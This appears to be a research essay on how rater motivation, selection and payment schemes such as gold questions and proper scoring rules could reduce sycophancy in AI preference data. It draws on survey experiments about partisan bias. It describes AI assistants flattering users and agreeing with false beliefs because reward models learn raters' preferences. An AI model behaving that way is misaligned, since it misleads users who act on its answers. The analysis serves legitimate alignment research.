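Political surveys are a convenient way to test this because Democrats and Republicans often answer even factual questions differently. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which some participants were paid for correct answers, one within a 2008 election survey and the other with online workers in 2012. The payments reduced the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other, according to the researchers' summary, as quoted in economist Bryan Caplan's blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. These averages cover only the questions on which the parties differed without payment.

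In the second experiment, the team also paid some people for admitting that they did not know, and the gap shrank by about 80%. Paying for correct answers alone gives someone who is unsure little reason to give up a partisan answer. Suppose a correct answer pays $1, and a respondent thinks that the answer flattering her party has a 25% chance of being right and the likeliest alternative 35%. Switching raises her expected earnings by only 10 cents, so if cheering for her party is worth 20 cents to her, she will keep cheering. An offer of 50 cents for "don't know" beats both the alternative, which is worth 35 cents to her, and the flattering answer, which is worth 45 cents (25 in expected earnings and 20 in satisfaction).

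The prices in that example are invented, but Bullock and colleagues found that people often recognise their own lack of knowledge. In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?*, Bullock says that the partisan gap collapses when people get even slight encouragement to say "I don't know", an option that raters lack when they have to choose between two answers.

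Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, compared paying people for correct answers with simply asking them to be accurate. They asked nationally representative samples of Americans about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to discourage looking up answers. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one group earned $2 per correct answer, while another read that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Both 2008 groups also expected to see how many questions they had answered correctly.

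The researchers measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favor of the respondent's party minus the percentage that erred against it. Across both studies, payment reduced this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. In the 2008 study alone, it fell from 9.9 points to 3.8 with payment and to 3.4 with the appeal.

The appeal cost nothing and reduced partisanship as much as paying $2 an answer, but it did not make people more accurate. The share of correct answers barely moved, from 33.2% to 33.5%, because respondents made fewer errors in favour of their own party but more against it. Payment did somewhat better, raising the share by 2.4 points in the same study and by 4.2 points across both studies. The 2008 groups in this comparison had only 200 to 250 people each, so the appeal and the payment may differ more than these figures show.

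Such overcorrection would be easy to miss in AI ratings. The user is always mistaken in a mixed pair, so raters who become suspicious of agreement in general will seem to have improved. Their errors would show only when the user is right and the agreeing answer is better. A fair test of an accuracy appeal therefore has to include both prompts where the user is right and prompts where the user is wrong.

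Prior and colleagues also found direct evidence that people know more than they report. Without payment or an appeal, respondents who knew more about politics in general gave more partisan answers, but either one eliminated this pattern. Neither made a difference for respondents with little political knowledge.

The combined effect of payment and appeal was about half as large when a question mentioned President Bush, although that difference could be due to chance.

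### Paying for truth and paying for approval

Another set of four experiments, with 3,364 Americans, tested accuracy payments on news headlines. Participants judged the same 16 headlines, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers appealing to Democrats and Republicans. Those in the payment group could earn up to $1 for judging them correctly. Payment reduced partisan bias (accepting more headlines that suit one's own party than the other party) by about 30%. Accuracy improved modestly. In the first experiment, participants judged an average of 11.0 headlines correctly with payment and 10.4 without it.

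Most of the improvement came from participants accepting more true headlines that favored the other party. In the first experiment, they accepted 52% of these with payment and 38% without. But payment did not make them significantly better at rejecting false headlines, even ones that favored their own party.

This kind of improvement may be enough for mixed pairs, because a rater can get them right by seeing that the correction is true. It would help less with thumbs-up ratings, where the rater sees a flattering answer without a correction and has to notice that it is false.

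The second experiment added a competing motive. Some participants earned money for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like, and others earned money both for that and for accuracy. Each person's score was the number of true headlines they accepted minus the number of false ones they accepted. The average score was 2.02 with no payment, 3.01 with payment for accuracy, 1.78 with payment for predicting approval and 2.42 with both payments. The score with both payments was not significantly better than the score with no payment.

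A rater who must judge both whether an answer is correct and whether the user will like it is in a similar position. If the result carries over, an accuracy bonus for such a task may be much less effective while raters are also thinking about approval.

The fourth experiment tried an unpaid appeal. Participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content damages a person's reputation. The text also asked them to be accurate and promised feedback on how they had done. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% with payment. The appeal did not significantly improve overall accuracy or reduce partisan bias. Its estimated effects on both were a little under half those of payment, and the experiment was too small to detect effects of that size reliably.

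### Insincere answers and lazy ones

Bullock and colleagues suggest that many partisans are cheerleading, which means giving an answer that makes their party look good instead of the one they believe. Caplan thinks the results fit another explanation equally well, in which partisans believe their answers but think with more discipline when a mistake costs them money. He thinks people are more likely to be intellectually lazy than deliberately deceptive.

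Prior and colleagues allow that some respondents may knowingly give a wrong answer, while others may guess based on party loyalty because a better guess would take more effort. The researchers call the overall pattern motivated responding, in contrast to motivated processing, where people dismiss unwelcome information when they encounter it.

Whether a rater is insincere or lazy makes little difference for training an assistant, because both give more accurate ratings when accuracy matters to them. A stronger motive to be accurate does little for raters who think carefully and still believe something false.

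### When people believe the error

The facts in these surveys were mostly public, and many of the headlines had already circulated. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) suspected that people would make more sincere errors about unfamiliar claims. They wrote tweet-length summaries of 20 findings from academic journals that few people outside the field would know, and altered half of them to contradict the evidence. Across three studies, 1,344 liberal and conservative Americans judged which claims were true.

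In the first study, a bonus or penalty of 10 cents per claim reduced partisan bias by 33.5%. In the second, the stakes were $1.50, and the reduction was only 21.6%. So 66 to 78% of the bias remained, and in the second study it cost participants an average of $7.20, more than half of the bonus they could have earned.

The third study tested whether people used ideology only to settle cases they were unsure about. Participants neither earned nor lost money for calling a claim false. Under the strictest terms, calling a claim true earned 50 cents if it was true and cost $1.50 if it was false, so it paid off only for someone who was more than 75% sure. These terms should have removed most of the bias if people used ideology only when unsure, but they removed 39% of it on true claims and 44% on false ones.

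Stein and colleagues conclude that people were confident in many of their mistakes. Their results support this better for false claims than for true ones. A participant who accepted a welcome falsehood risked $1.50, but one who rejected an unwelcome truth gave up only 50 cents, and may have been willing to lose that much to avoid endorsing the claim.

Payment removed about 30% of the bias in the headline experiments and 22 to 34% in the study by Stein and colleagues. The results seem further apart than they are because the first team emphasises how much bias payment removed, while Stein and colleagues emphasise how much was left. Only Bullock and colleagues and Prior and colleagues found clearly larger reductions, and they asked about public facts that respondents had some chance of knowing.

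People can also be sincerely wrong about whom to trust. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, asked 3,206 Americans to rate the truth of ten headlines with no political content. They then saw a rating from someone described as either a Republican who had voted for Trump or a Democrat who had voted for Biden, and rated the headline again. This advice always matched the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so following it was the best strategy for everyone.

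Democrats moved less toward the advice when it came from a Republican, while Republicans treated both sources alike. Raising the maximum reward for the second rating from one cent to $10 did not significantly narrow the difference. The larger reward should have narrowed it if Democrats had been resisting good advice out of dislike.

Zhang and Rand found a better explanation when they asked participants which party's supporters were better at the task. Democrats wrongly believed that their own side was better, and higher financial stakes did not change their answer. But participants who learned that the other side had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons became about 19 percentage points more inclined to think the other side was better overall. The researchers did not test whether people then took more of the other side's advice. Still, the results suggest that sincerely mistaken raters need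 information more than motivation.

### Trying harder without judging better

Even people with no preferred conclusion may not judge better when they try harder. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with 1,236 students in Nairobi in which the stakes were raised a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The tasks covered four well-known errors, including base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and anchoring (letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate).

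Enke and colleagues found that the students took 40% longer to respond when the stakes were very high, so they were evidently trying, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The largest gains came from relying less on intuition. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and colleagues report that experts had predicted larger improvements.

This doesn't contradict the survey experiments, because nobody has a partisan reason to neglect a base rate. The students lacked a method, and paying them could not give them one. Kunda had similarly argued that an accuracy goal reduces a bias only if people have a better way of reasoning, recognise that it is better, and can use it when they need it.

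When those conditions hold, wanting to be accurate can help considerably. Kunda reviews experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to others or thought the judgments would affect a real person's life. These people relied less on first impressions, were less influenced by ethnic stereotypes when grading essays, and anchored less on arbitrary numbers. But they had no reason to prefer one conclusion to another, so the experiments don't show whether accuracy goals can overcome a wish for validation.

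More thought sometimes makes judgment worse. People who expected to have to justify their predictions about someone were more likely than others to let irrelevant details weaken those predictions, apparently because they tried to take everything into account. A conscientious rater could make the same mistake with a long, flattering answer full of details irrelevant to whether it is correct.

Kunda reports that telling people they would have to justify their judgment reduced bias if they were told before seeing the evidence, but had no effect if they were told after seeing it and before judging. A reminder to be accurate therefore probably belongs before the prompt and the two answers, since one beside the voting button may come too late.

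### From party loyalty to a user's feelings

The first difference between preference rating and these experiments is that raters answer an opinion question, "Which response is better?", rather than a factual one. Prior and colleagues conclude that partisans tend to treat factual questions as opinion questions until something motivates them to do otherwise. But a preference rater who knowingly picks the kinder answer has not misreported anything, so an accuracy bonus or appeal would need to come with a question that has a correct answer, such as which response contains fewer false claims.

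Annotators also have different motives from partisans. A partisan answering a survey is defending a group and may enjoy doing so. A paid annotator rating a stranger's conversation has no such loyalty, so a mild appeal for accuracy might be enough to outweigh the wish to be kind. But annotators may also be insincere less often, which would leave the appeal less to correct. Their errors could come mostly from ignorance or persuasive writing, as they probably did in Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions.

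Users who rate answers to their own questions have more at stake personally. Someone who asks about a quarrel with a flatmate may sincerely believe they behaved well, and Kunda's account explains how they could build an honest-seeming case for that belief from selected memories. There is also no answer key for the quarrel, so it is hard to pay users for being right.

Whether a reduction in bias is large enough depends on how often raters would be wrong without the bias. Suppose 60% of raters in mixed pairs pick the false answer that agrees with their view. Some of them would have picked it even if it had matched nobody's view, because it was well written or because they knew too little to see the problem. The rest is the agreement effect, which is roughly comparable to the partisan gap in the surveys. The table applies reductions of 30, 55 and 80%, about the sizes found in the headline experiments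 and by Bullock and colleagues, to three invented groups of raters.

| Raters who would pick the false answer anyway | Agreement effect reduced by 30% | Reduced by 55% | Reduced by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 52.5% | 46% | 40% |
| 45% | 55.5% | 52% | 48% |
| 55% | 58.5% | 57% | 56% |

If all pairs are alike, the agreeing answer's share has to fall below 50%. A 30% reduction is not enough for any of the three groups, and a 55% reduction is enough only when raters would be wrong 35% of the time anyway. When more than half of raters would be wrong anyway, increasing motivation is enough only if it also improves their judgment of content. Those raters need better knowledge or better evidence.

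Caplan argues that real elections resemble the unpaid condition of these experiments, because voters lose nothing personally by voting on a false belief. A thumbs-up button is similar, since a person who rewards a flattering answer loses nothing immediately by being wrong. Showing that paid annotators judge well when accuracy matters to them would not make the data from that button any more accurate.

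## Finding raters who already care about being right

A developer can look for raters who already care about accuracy instead of paying raters to care. Such people are usually said to have intrinsic motivation, which psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define as doing something because it is satisfying in itself, not for a separate result such as money or praise. That definition is too broad to identify the raters a developer wants, because someone can love rating answers without particularly caring whether the verdicts are true.

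### Enjoyment, truth and reputation

Three annotators might all work carefully and say they love the job. Ana enjoys reading strange questions. Ben wants his verdicts to be true. Carla wants her colleagues to think she is never wrong.

One evening, each of them realises that a verdict from that morning was wrong. Nobody will ever check it, and fixing it would take five unpaid minutes and leave a note on their record. Ben fixes his mistake anyway, while Ana has moved on to something more interesting and Carla has a good reason to leave hers alone.

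Their motives also matter when they compare a flattering answer with a correction. Ana's enjoyment gives her no reason to prefer either. Carla will pick whichever she expects her reviewers to pick, which is the correction if they are strict and the flattering answer if they aren't. Only Ben has a motive to choose the correction because it is correct, and even he will choose wrongly if he shares the user's mistake.

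Only Ana's motivation is strictly intrinsic by Ryan and Deci's definition. Ben values a result, which they would class as an outside goal that he has made his own. Research on intrinsic motivation is largely about people like Ana, so a developer who wants raters like Ben can't assume that its findings apply to them.

### Does intrinsic motivation improve the work?

Intrinsic motivation generally goes with better work. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled 40 years of studies from schools, workplaces and laboratories. When they considered motivation and incentives together, intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Choosing between two answers depends on quality, so this favours looking for motivated raters. But much of the evidence is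 correlational, and people tend to enjoy what they are good at.

Two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, changed workers' motives directly. In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2011), Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues asked workers to count malaria parasites in images of blood. Describing the task as a way of helping others improved accuracy, while higher pay did not. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner had about 2,500 workers label cells in medical images. Workers told that they were labelling tumour cells to help medical researchers did more work than workers given no explanation, but not significantly better work. A third group, told that their labels would be thrown away, did worse work.

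The experiments disagree about whether meaning raises quality. The safer lesson is that raters should not come to believe that nobody uses their verdicts.

Neither task involved anyone whose feelings the right answer might hurt, and whether a cell is infected is a matter of fact. If a developer tells raters that they are helping the people who asked the questions, some will take this as a reason to be accurate and others as a reason to be nice. The developer would therefore have to specify what kind of help counts, for example by telling raters that users will act on what they read.

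Some psychologists also worry that payment weakens the motivation people start with, an effect known as crowding out. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle with or without a reward, and the researchers then leave them alone to see whether they carry on. People who had expected a tangible reward for doing the puzzle, finishing it or doing it well carried on less, while people who were praised carried on more.

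Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) disputed how far rewards undermine intrinsic motivation in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues*. They found harm when the task was interesting and the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. For dull tasks, they found that rewards made people more willing to continue.

Both sides mostly measured whether people keep going once the reward stops, which matters for volunteers but much less for annotators on a contract. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) measured performance during the task. Students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those with no bonus got about 28 right, those with a tiny bonus per correct answer got about 23, and those with a bonus ten or thirty times larger got about 34 or 35. The larger bonuses helped, but a token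 bonus can make people treat the work as a badly paid job instead of a matter of conscience.

### Which traits predict resistance to flattery

Asking applicants whether they value the truth would probably screen out very few. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people who were asked what they expect from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, but the participants in their own study marked down the accuracy-first assistant.

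Standard personality measures don't look promising either. Cheng and colleagues recorded their participants' age, gender and race, their attitudes to AI and use of it, and their scores on a ten-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits. Some of these, including gender, AI use and agreeableness, affected ratings overall. But no trait significantly changed how much better people rated the sycophantic assistant than the other one. That difference is what would enter a reward model, and it stays the same if a rater gives both answers an extra point.

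This null result is limited by a noisy ten-item measure, with only two items per personality trait. Detecting a modest difference between types of people also takes more participants than detecting the overall preference. The measure omits the traits that seem most relevant, such as enjoying hard thinking or being willing to change one's mind.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did measure one of these. Their participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an AI advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In three of the four experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire on how easily they are persuaded. Need for cognition, a disposition to enjoy effortful thinking, mattered most of the traits it covered. For each standard deviation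 a person scored above average on this trait, the advisor's chance of persuading them fell by 3.9 percentage points.

That effect is real but small. Suppose it carried over to mixed pairs and 60% of ordinary raters picked the agreeing answer. The top fifth of applicants average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so hiring only them would lower the figure to about 55%. Hiring only the top twentieth would lower it to 52%. Either way, most raters would still pick the agreeing answer, so training would still make the assistant more sycophantic.

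Knowledge made a larger difference. Among participants who started with the right answer, the advisor's predicted success was 82% for those who were 50% confident and 60% for those who were 90% confident, so people who were confidently right were the hardest to mislead. Those who started with the wrong answer were about as easy to persuade at either confidence level (83% and 77%), which is encouraging for corrections. Confidence was not assigned, though, so participants who were sure and correct may have differed in other ways.

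Jones and colleagues also found that an advisor's odds of success were about two and a half times as high when it flattered the participant in its opening message. They did not assign flattery at random, and their advisors often argued against the participant's view, which is nearly the reverse of sycophancy. The finding is about flattery as an aid to persuasion and does not show how people rate an assistant that simply shares their opinion.

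Intellectual humility, roughly the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong, is another candidate. A common questionnaire measures it as openness to revising one's views, respect for other people's views, a lack of overconfidence, and the ability to hear disagreement without taking it personally. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that intellectually humble people were better at filtering out pseudoscience written by AI and stayed receptive to accurate information. Raters need this selectivity, because someone who distrusts everything will also reject answers that rightly agree with the user. However, the study concerns belief in health claims, which is a different weakness from enjoying a compliment. A rater's humility score may also change over time, since *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated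 Reflective Dialogue* (2026) presents humility as something that a conversation with an AI can change.

Questionnaires are also easy to fake. Tests of actively open-minded thinking include questions about whether people should consider evidence against their beliefs, and an applicant who wants the job can tell which answers will score well.

A developer could instead watch what applicants choose. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to report that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to report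 that their choice gave the most objective advice.

Nearly half of these people rejected the flattering assistant after trying it, so this choice could help select raters. But a person may pick the challenging assistant because they enjoy arguing, and once applicants learn what the test is for, they will all pick it.

### Records, credentials and screening tests

A track record is harder to fake than a self-report, because it measures whether people were right. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament backed by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. Each year the most accurate 2% joined elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic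 Predictions* that these "superforecasters" kept their lead in later years, so their records were not just luck.

For raters, the equivalent is a record on mixed pairs with known answers. The record has to be fairly long, because a high score on a short one can be luck. If 100 applicants chose at random on 20 pairs, there would be an 88% chance that at least one got 15 or more right, and a careless developer would hire that person as an excellent rater. Retesting the best applicants on fresh pairs solves this cheaply.

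Applicants can inflate their record by learning the test's pattern. If the user is wrong in every test item, an applicant who always picks the answer that disagrees gets a perfect score, so some items need a user who is right. Forecasters who choose their own questions can stick to easy ones, and raters who can skip items will do the same. A record on trivia may also reveal little about how someone handles questions they feel strongly about.

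Domain experts have the knowledge that protected the confident participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. This makes them the natural remedy for self-agreement, since a physiologist, for example, is unlikely to believe that muscle turns into fat. A stake in the answer can also help if the rater loses something when the answer is wrong, as a nurse would if she had to follow the advice on a ward. But a professor who has defended a theory for twenty years stands to lose if it is corrected. A degree doesn't show which kind of stake a rater has, if any, and it doesn't guarantee much knowledge of questions just outside the rater's field.

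AI developers have mostly used a different kind of test. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote sample answers. OpenAI preferred applicants whose flags and rankings matched its researchers' and whose sample answers the researchers rated highly.

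This measures how closely an applicant resembles the researchers. It will favour people who are careful about flattery if the researchers are, but if the researchers have a slight weakness for agreeable answers, it will favour people who share it, and the high agreement between raters will look like quality. It also favours Carla, who is good at guessing what reviewers want.

Anthropic did not filter the crowd workers behind hh-rlhf by agreement, and its researchers later agreed with those workers on only about 63% of comparisons (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

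Developers should also test the instructions that raters work under. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' procedure for AI judges would adapt well to this. They name a value, present scenarios that each have a sycophantic and a more appropriate answer, and ask a language model which answer a judge who strongly prioritised that value would prefer. A developer could test the values in its own hiring criteria the same way. If the model picks the sycophantic answer for "supportive" in most scenarios, advertising for supportive people is a mistake.

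### Volunteers who judge answers to their own questions

Chatbot Arena is a hard case for the idea that unpaid enthusiasts will be good judges. Visitors to the website type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They do this without pay, out of curiosity or enjoyment, so by Ryan and Deci's definition they are about as intrinsically motivated as raters can be.

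Yet presentation has swayed their votes. *Does Style Matter?*, a 2024 analysis by the Arena team, estimated how much an answer's length and formatting affected its chance of winning. Length mattered most by a wide margin, and the ranking of several well-known models changed once the team adjusted for style. Longer answers are sometimes better, so part of this effect may reflect sound judgment. But these voters also showed the strongest lean toward agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found anywhere, on moral and interpersonal claims where the user was in the wrong.

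The Arena mostly attracts voters like Ana. It gives them no way to find out whether they were right, and most have little reason to look anything up. Voters also write their own prompts, which may matter more than whether they are paid.

Shapira and colleagues call this arrangement author-coupled and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than rating by independent people does. They reason that when a prompt contains a false belief, its author usually holds that belief, so an author who rates the answers will tend to judge the agreeing one correct. An independent rater is less likely to hold that belief.

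A little algebra shows when this should matter. Let $m$ be the share of independent raters who hold the misconception, $a$ the rate at which believers pick the agreeing answer, and $k$ the rate for people who know better. Independent raters then pick it at a rate of $ma + (1-m)k$. If authors behave like other believers, they pick it at rate $a$, and the difference is

$$a - \big[ma + (1-m)k\big] = (1-m)(a-k)$$

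Independent rating protects a model against unusual errors but does very little about popular ones. In the first section's invented pool, 40% of raters shared the mistake, and believers picked the agreeing answer 90% of the time, compared with 40% for informed raters. Overall, that pool picks the agreeing answer 30 points less often than authors would. At strength 1, training on the authors' votes would raise a model's agreement from 30% to 79%, while training on the pool's votes would raise it to 39%. But if 90% of people share the mistake, independent raters pick the agreeing answer 85% of the time, only five points less often than authors.

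Authors may not behave like other believers, though. Putting a view in writing might make them defend it more firmly, which would make author-coupling worse than the formula implies. Or they might be less sure than most, since people often ask about a claim because they have started to doubt it. Someone who needs working code or a correct dose also has a strong practical reason to want the truth, so the conjecture could plausibly fail for such questions and hold for questions about a quarrel with a flatmate.

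Shapira and colleagues do not test it. To test it well, researchers would first record what several hundred people believe about a set of factual claims. Each person would then write a question in their own words about a claim they had got wrong, and the researchers would prepare an agreeing and a correcting answer of similar length and warmth. Three people would judge each pair of answers: the person who wrote the question, a stranger who holds the same false belief, and a stranger who knows the claim is wrong. Any difference between the question writer and the stranger who shares the belief would be the effect of having written the question, while any difference between the two strangers would mainly be the effect of the belief.

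Such a study would need roughly 385 independent votes in each group, an affordable number, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50%. The researchers could then fit one reward model to the authors' votes and another to those of randomly chosen strangers, train a copy of the same assistant with each, and compare the two copies on new misconceptions and on questions where the user is right.

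### Whose preferences remain after selection

The obvious objection to selecting raters this way is that an assistant serves everybody, and humble, well-informed people with excellent records don't represent all its users. Developers collect human ratings partly to learn what people want. If they keep only the raters they approve of, the ratings may reflect the developers' own preferences instead.

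Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Position* that selection changes the verdicts, and argue that many ratings reflect no settled preference. In one dataset, the same person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Their main test of filtering used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated on a 100-point scale how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in that person's ratings of randomly chosen requests, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

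The more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

That percentage is probably too high. In the paper's appendix, a simulation with panels of five raters found that the majority changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) when only consistent raters took part, and on 11 prompts when only inconsistent raters did. Together the two counts come to 18.7% of the prompts, which suggests that the reported percentage is their sum. Even 11% is a large effect for a filter that sounds like routine quality control.

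It is also unclear whether the filter keeps the better raters. A rater who gives every request about self-harm a 90 has no variation within the theme and counts as very consistent, while one who separates a worried parent's question from a request for instructions will vary more and may count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. The filter has a more basic flaw as a remedy for agreement bias, because a rater who always sides with the user is perfectly consistent and would pass.

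Selecting raters by personal traits would not have filtered them in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from age, education, politics, religion, psychological scores and other traits, with almost no success. The theme of a request accounted for over four times as much of the variation in inconsistency as the rater's identity. A rater's consistency can evidently vary by topic, which is a reason to keep raters' records by topic.

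*PluriHarms* found that raters' traits did predict the harm ratings themselves, often in combination with one another. So a developer who hires raters by personality or background for this kind of task risks changing whose values count without getting steadier judgments.

The best reply to the objection is to divide the work between two groups of raters. People with relevant knowledge and a record of being right can judge factual claims, such as whether muscle turns into fat. The answer does not depend on whom one asks, and a user who gets it wrong loses nothing when a physiologist outvotes them. Questions about what is harmful, polite or worth the risk can go to a broad sample of the public, whose disagreements are part of what the developer wants to know.

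This requires asking raters more than which answer is better. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so checking for consistency won't reveal the difference. Asking about accuracy and tone separately would at least show which one a rater had in mind, and would let a developer send the two questions to different people.

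Many prompts mix factual questions with personal ones. A user who asks whether to stop taking a medicine because it makes them miserable is asking both a medical question and a question about their own life, and one answer has to deal with both. Somebody also has to decide which claims are factual, and that decision can introduce the developer's opinions into the ratings as easily as the choice of raters can.

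The flatmate quarrel is harder still, because it has no factual part that an expert could judge. A broad panel of strangers would at least have no self-image at stake. The Community Alignment annotators leaned against agreement on invalid claims of this kind, but only by a margin that grading errors could explain.

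## Paying for correct ratings without paying for conformity

Raters who care about being right still respond to how a developer checks and pays them. Most rating tasks have no answer key, so a common check is whether a rater agrees with other raters or with a supervisor. This catches careless raters when mistakes are scattered, but when many raters make the same mistake, a bonus for agreement rewards them for it.

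### When most raters are wrong

Suppose 70% of raters believe that muscle turns into fat, and each rater earns $1 for picking the same answer as another rater chosen at random. An informed rater expects to earn 30 cents for picking the correction and 70 cents for picking the flattering answer, so honesty costs 40 cents per item. Ben, the annotator who wants his verdicts to be true, might accept that loss for a while, but Carla, who wants her colleagues to think she is never wrong, would switch at once. A misinformed rater earns the 70 cents by answering sincerely and has no reason to reconsider.

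If all the informed raters gave in, the chance that two random raters agree would rise from 58% to 100%. Agreement is the usual measure of quality, so the ratings would get a perfect score even though none of them were correct.

Hiring more raters doesn't remove an error that many of them share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* is about the strain of rating work, but its simple model applies to any shared error. If a fraction $f$ of ratings come from people whose preferences have shifted by $\delta$, the average vote moves by $f\delta$, however many raters there are. With 20% of ratings shifted by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points. A pool that picked the agreeing answer 48% of the time would then pick it 51% of the time, which is past the point where training starts to increase sycophancy.

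The paper also shows how a large workforce can give false confidence. Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions tend to make the same errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their votes carry about as much information as 48 independent votes. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. But a check based on agreement will not detect an error that the raters share, whether it comes from strain, a popular misconception or a habit of being kind.

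### Gold questions

A gold question is a rating item whose correct answer the developer already knows. Mixing gold questions in with ordinary items lets the developer pay raters for correct verdicts instead of popular ones. Gold questions also affect how raters judge the ordinary items, as long as raters can't tell the two apart.

Suppose a share $g$ of items are gold, each correct gold answer earns a bonus $b$, and a rater thinks the correction has a probability $p$ of being right. Since any item might be gold, she expects to earn $gbp$ by picking the correction and $gb(1-p)$ by picking the flattering answer. Her financial reason to pick the correction is the difference:

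$$gb(2p-1)$$

If one item in ten is gold, the bonus is $2 and a rater is 90% sure that the correction is right, her expected bonus is 16 cents higher if she picks the correction than if she picks the kinder answer. She will pick the correction if being kind to the user is worth 10 cents to her. If she is only 70% sure, the difference is 8 cents, and she will pick the kinder answer.

Under the same formula, a rater who is 90% sure that the misconception is true expects to earn 16 cents more by voting for it. Gold questions therefore motivate raters who know the right answer to give it, much as accuracy payments did in the political surveys. They help with misinformed raters mainly by letting the developer identify them.

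The bonus for gold questions also has to outweigh what raters can earn by conforming. If one item in ten is gold and raters still earn $1 for matching a colleague, an informed rater who is certain of the answer needs a gold bonus of more than $4 to give up the 40 cents gained by conforming.

The calculation no longer holds if raters can recognise the gold items, because they will then answer those carefully and the rest however they like. Raters may recognise gold items because the items repeat, because one answer is unusually bad, or because the user in them is always wrong. The answer key can also be wrong, or reflect its author's own preference for agreeable answers.

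Developers must also decide how to turn a gold score into pay. A pass mark is simple, but Ipeirotis (2011) warned in a talk on crowd work that it gives good workers no reason to exceed it and gets rid of decent workers who fall just below it. He recommended paying workers according to their estimated quality. His measure compares how uncertain the true answer remains after a worker's label with how uncertain it remains after a random label.

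This quality score suits agreement bias well. Suppose the user is right in half of a set of gold pairs. A rater who always picks the agreeing answer gets half the pairs right, which may look mediocre but tolerable. But that rater's vote leaves each answer with a 50% chance of being correct, as a random vote would, so the quality score is zero. A rater who is right 90% of the time, both when the user is right and when the user is wrong, scores 0.64.

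### Paying for honest probabilities

A vote doesn't show how sure the rater is, so developers could instead ask raters for the probability that the correction is right and pay them according to a proper scoring rule. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) define a strictly proper rule as one under which reporting your true belief is the only way to maximise your expected score.

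The two best-known rules are the Brier (or quadratic) rule and the logarithmic rule. If a rater reports the probability $y$, they pay as follows:

| Rule | If the correction is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, scaled from 0 to 1 | $1-(1-y)^2$ | $1-y^2$ |
| Logarithmic | $\ln y$ | $\ln(1-y)$ |

To see why honesty pays under the Brier rule, suppose the rater's real belief is $p$. Her expected score is

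$$p\,[1-(1-y)^2] + (1-p)(1-y^2) = 1-p+p^2-(y-p)^2$$

She controls only $y$, which appears only in the last term. That term penalizes her by the squared difference between her report and her belief, so she does best by setting $y=p$. If she is 70% sure and reports 70%, she expects 0.79. Reporting 100% lowers this to 0.70, and reporting 50% lowers it to 0.75.

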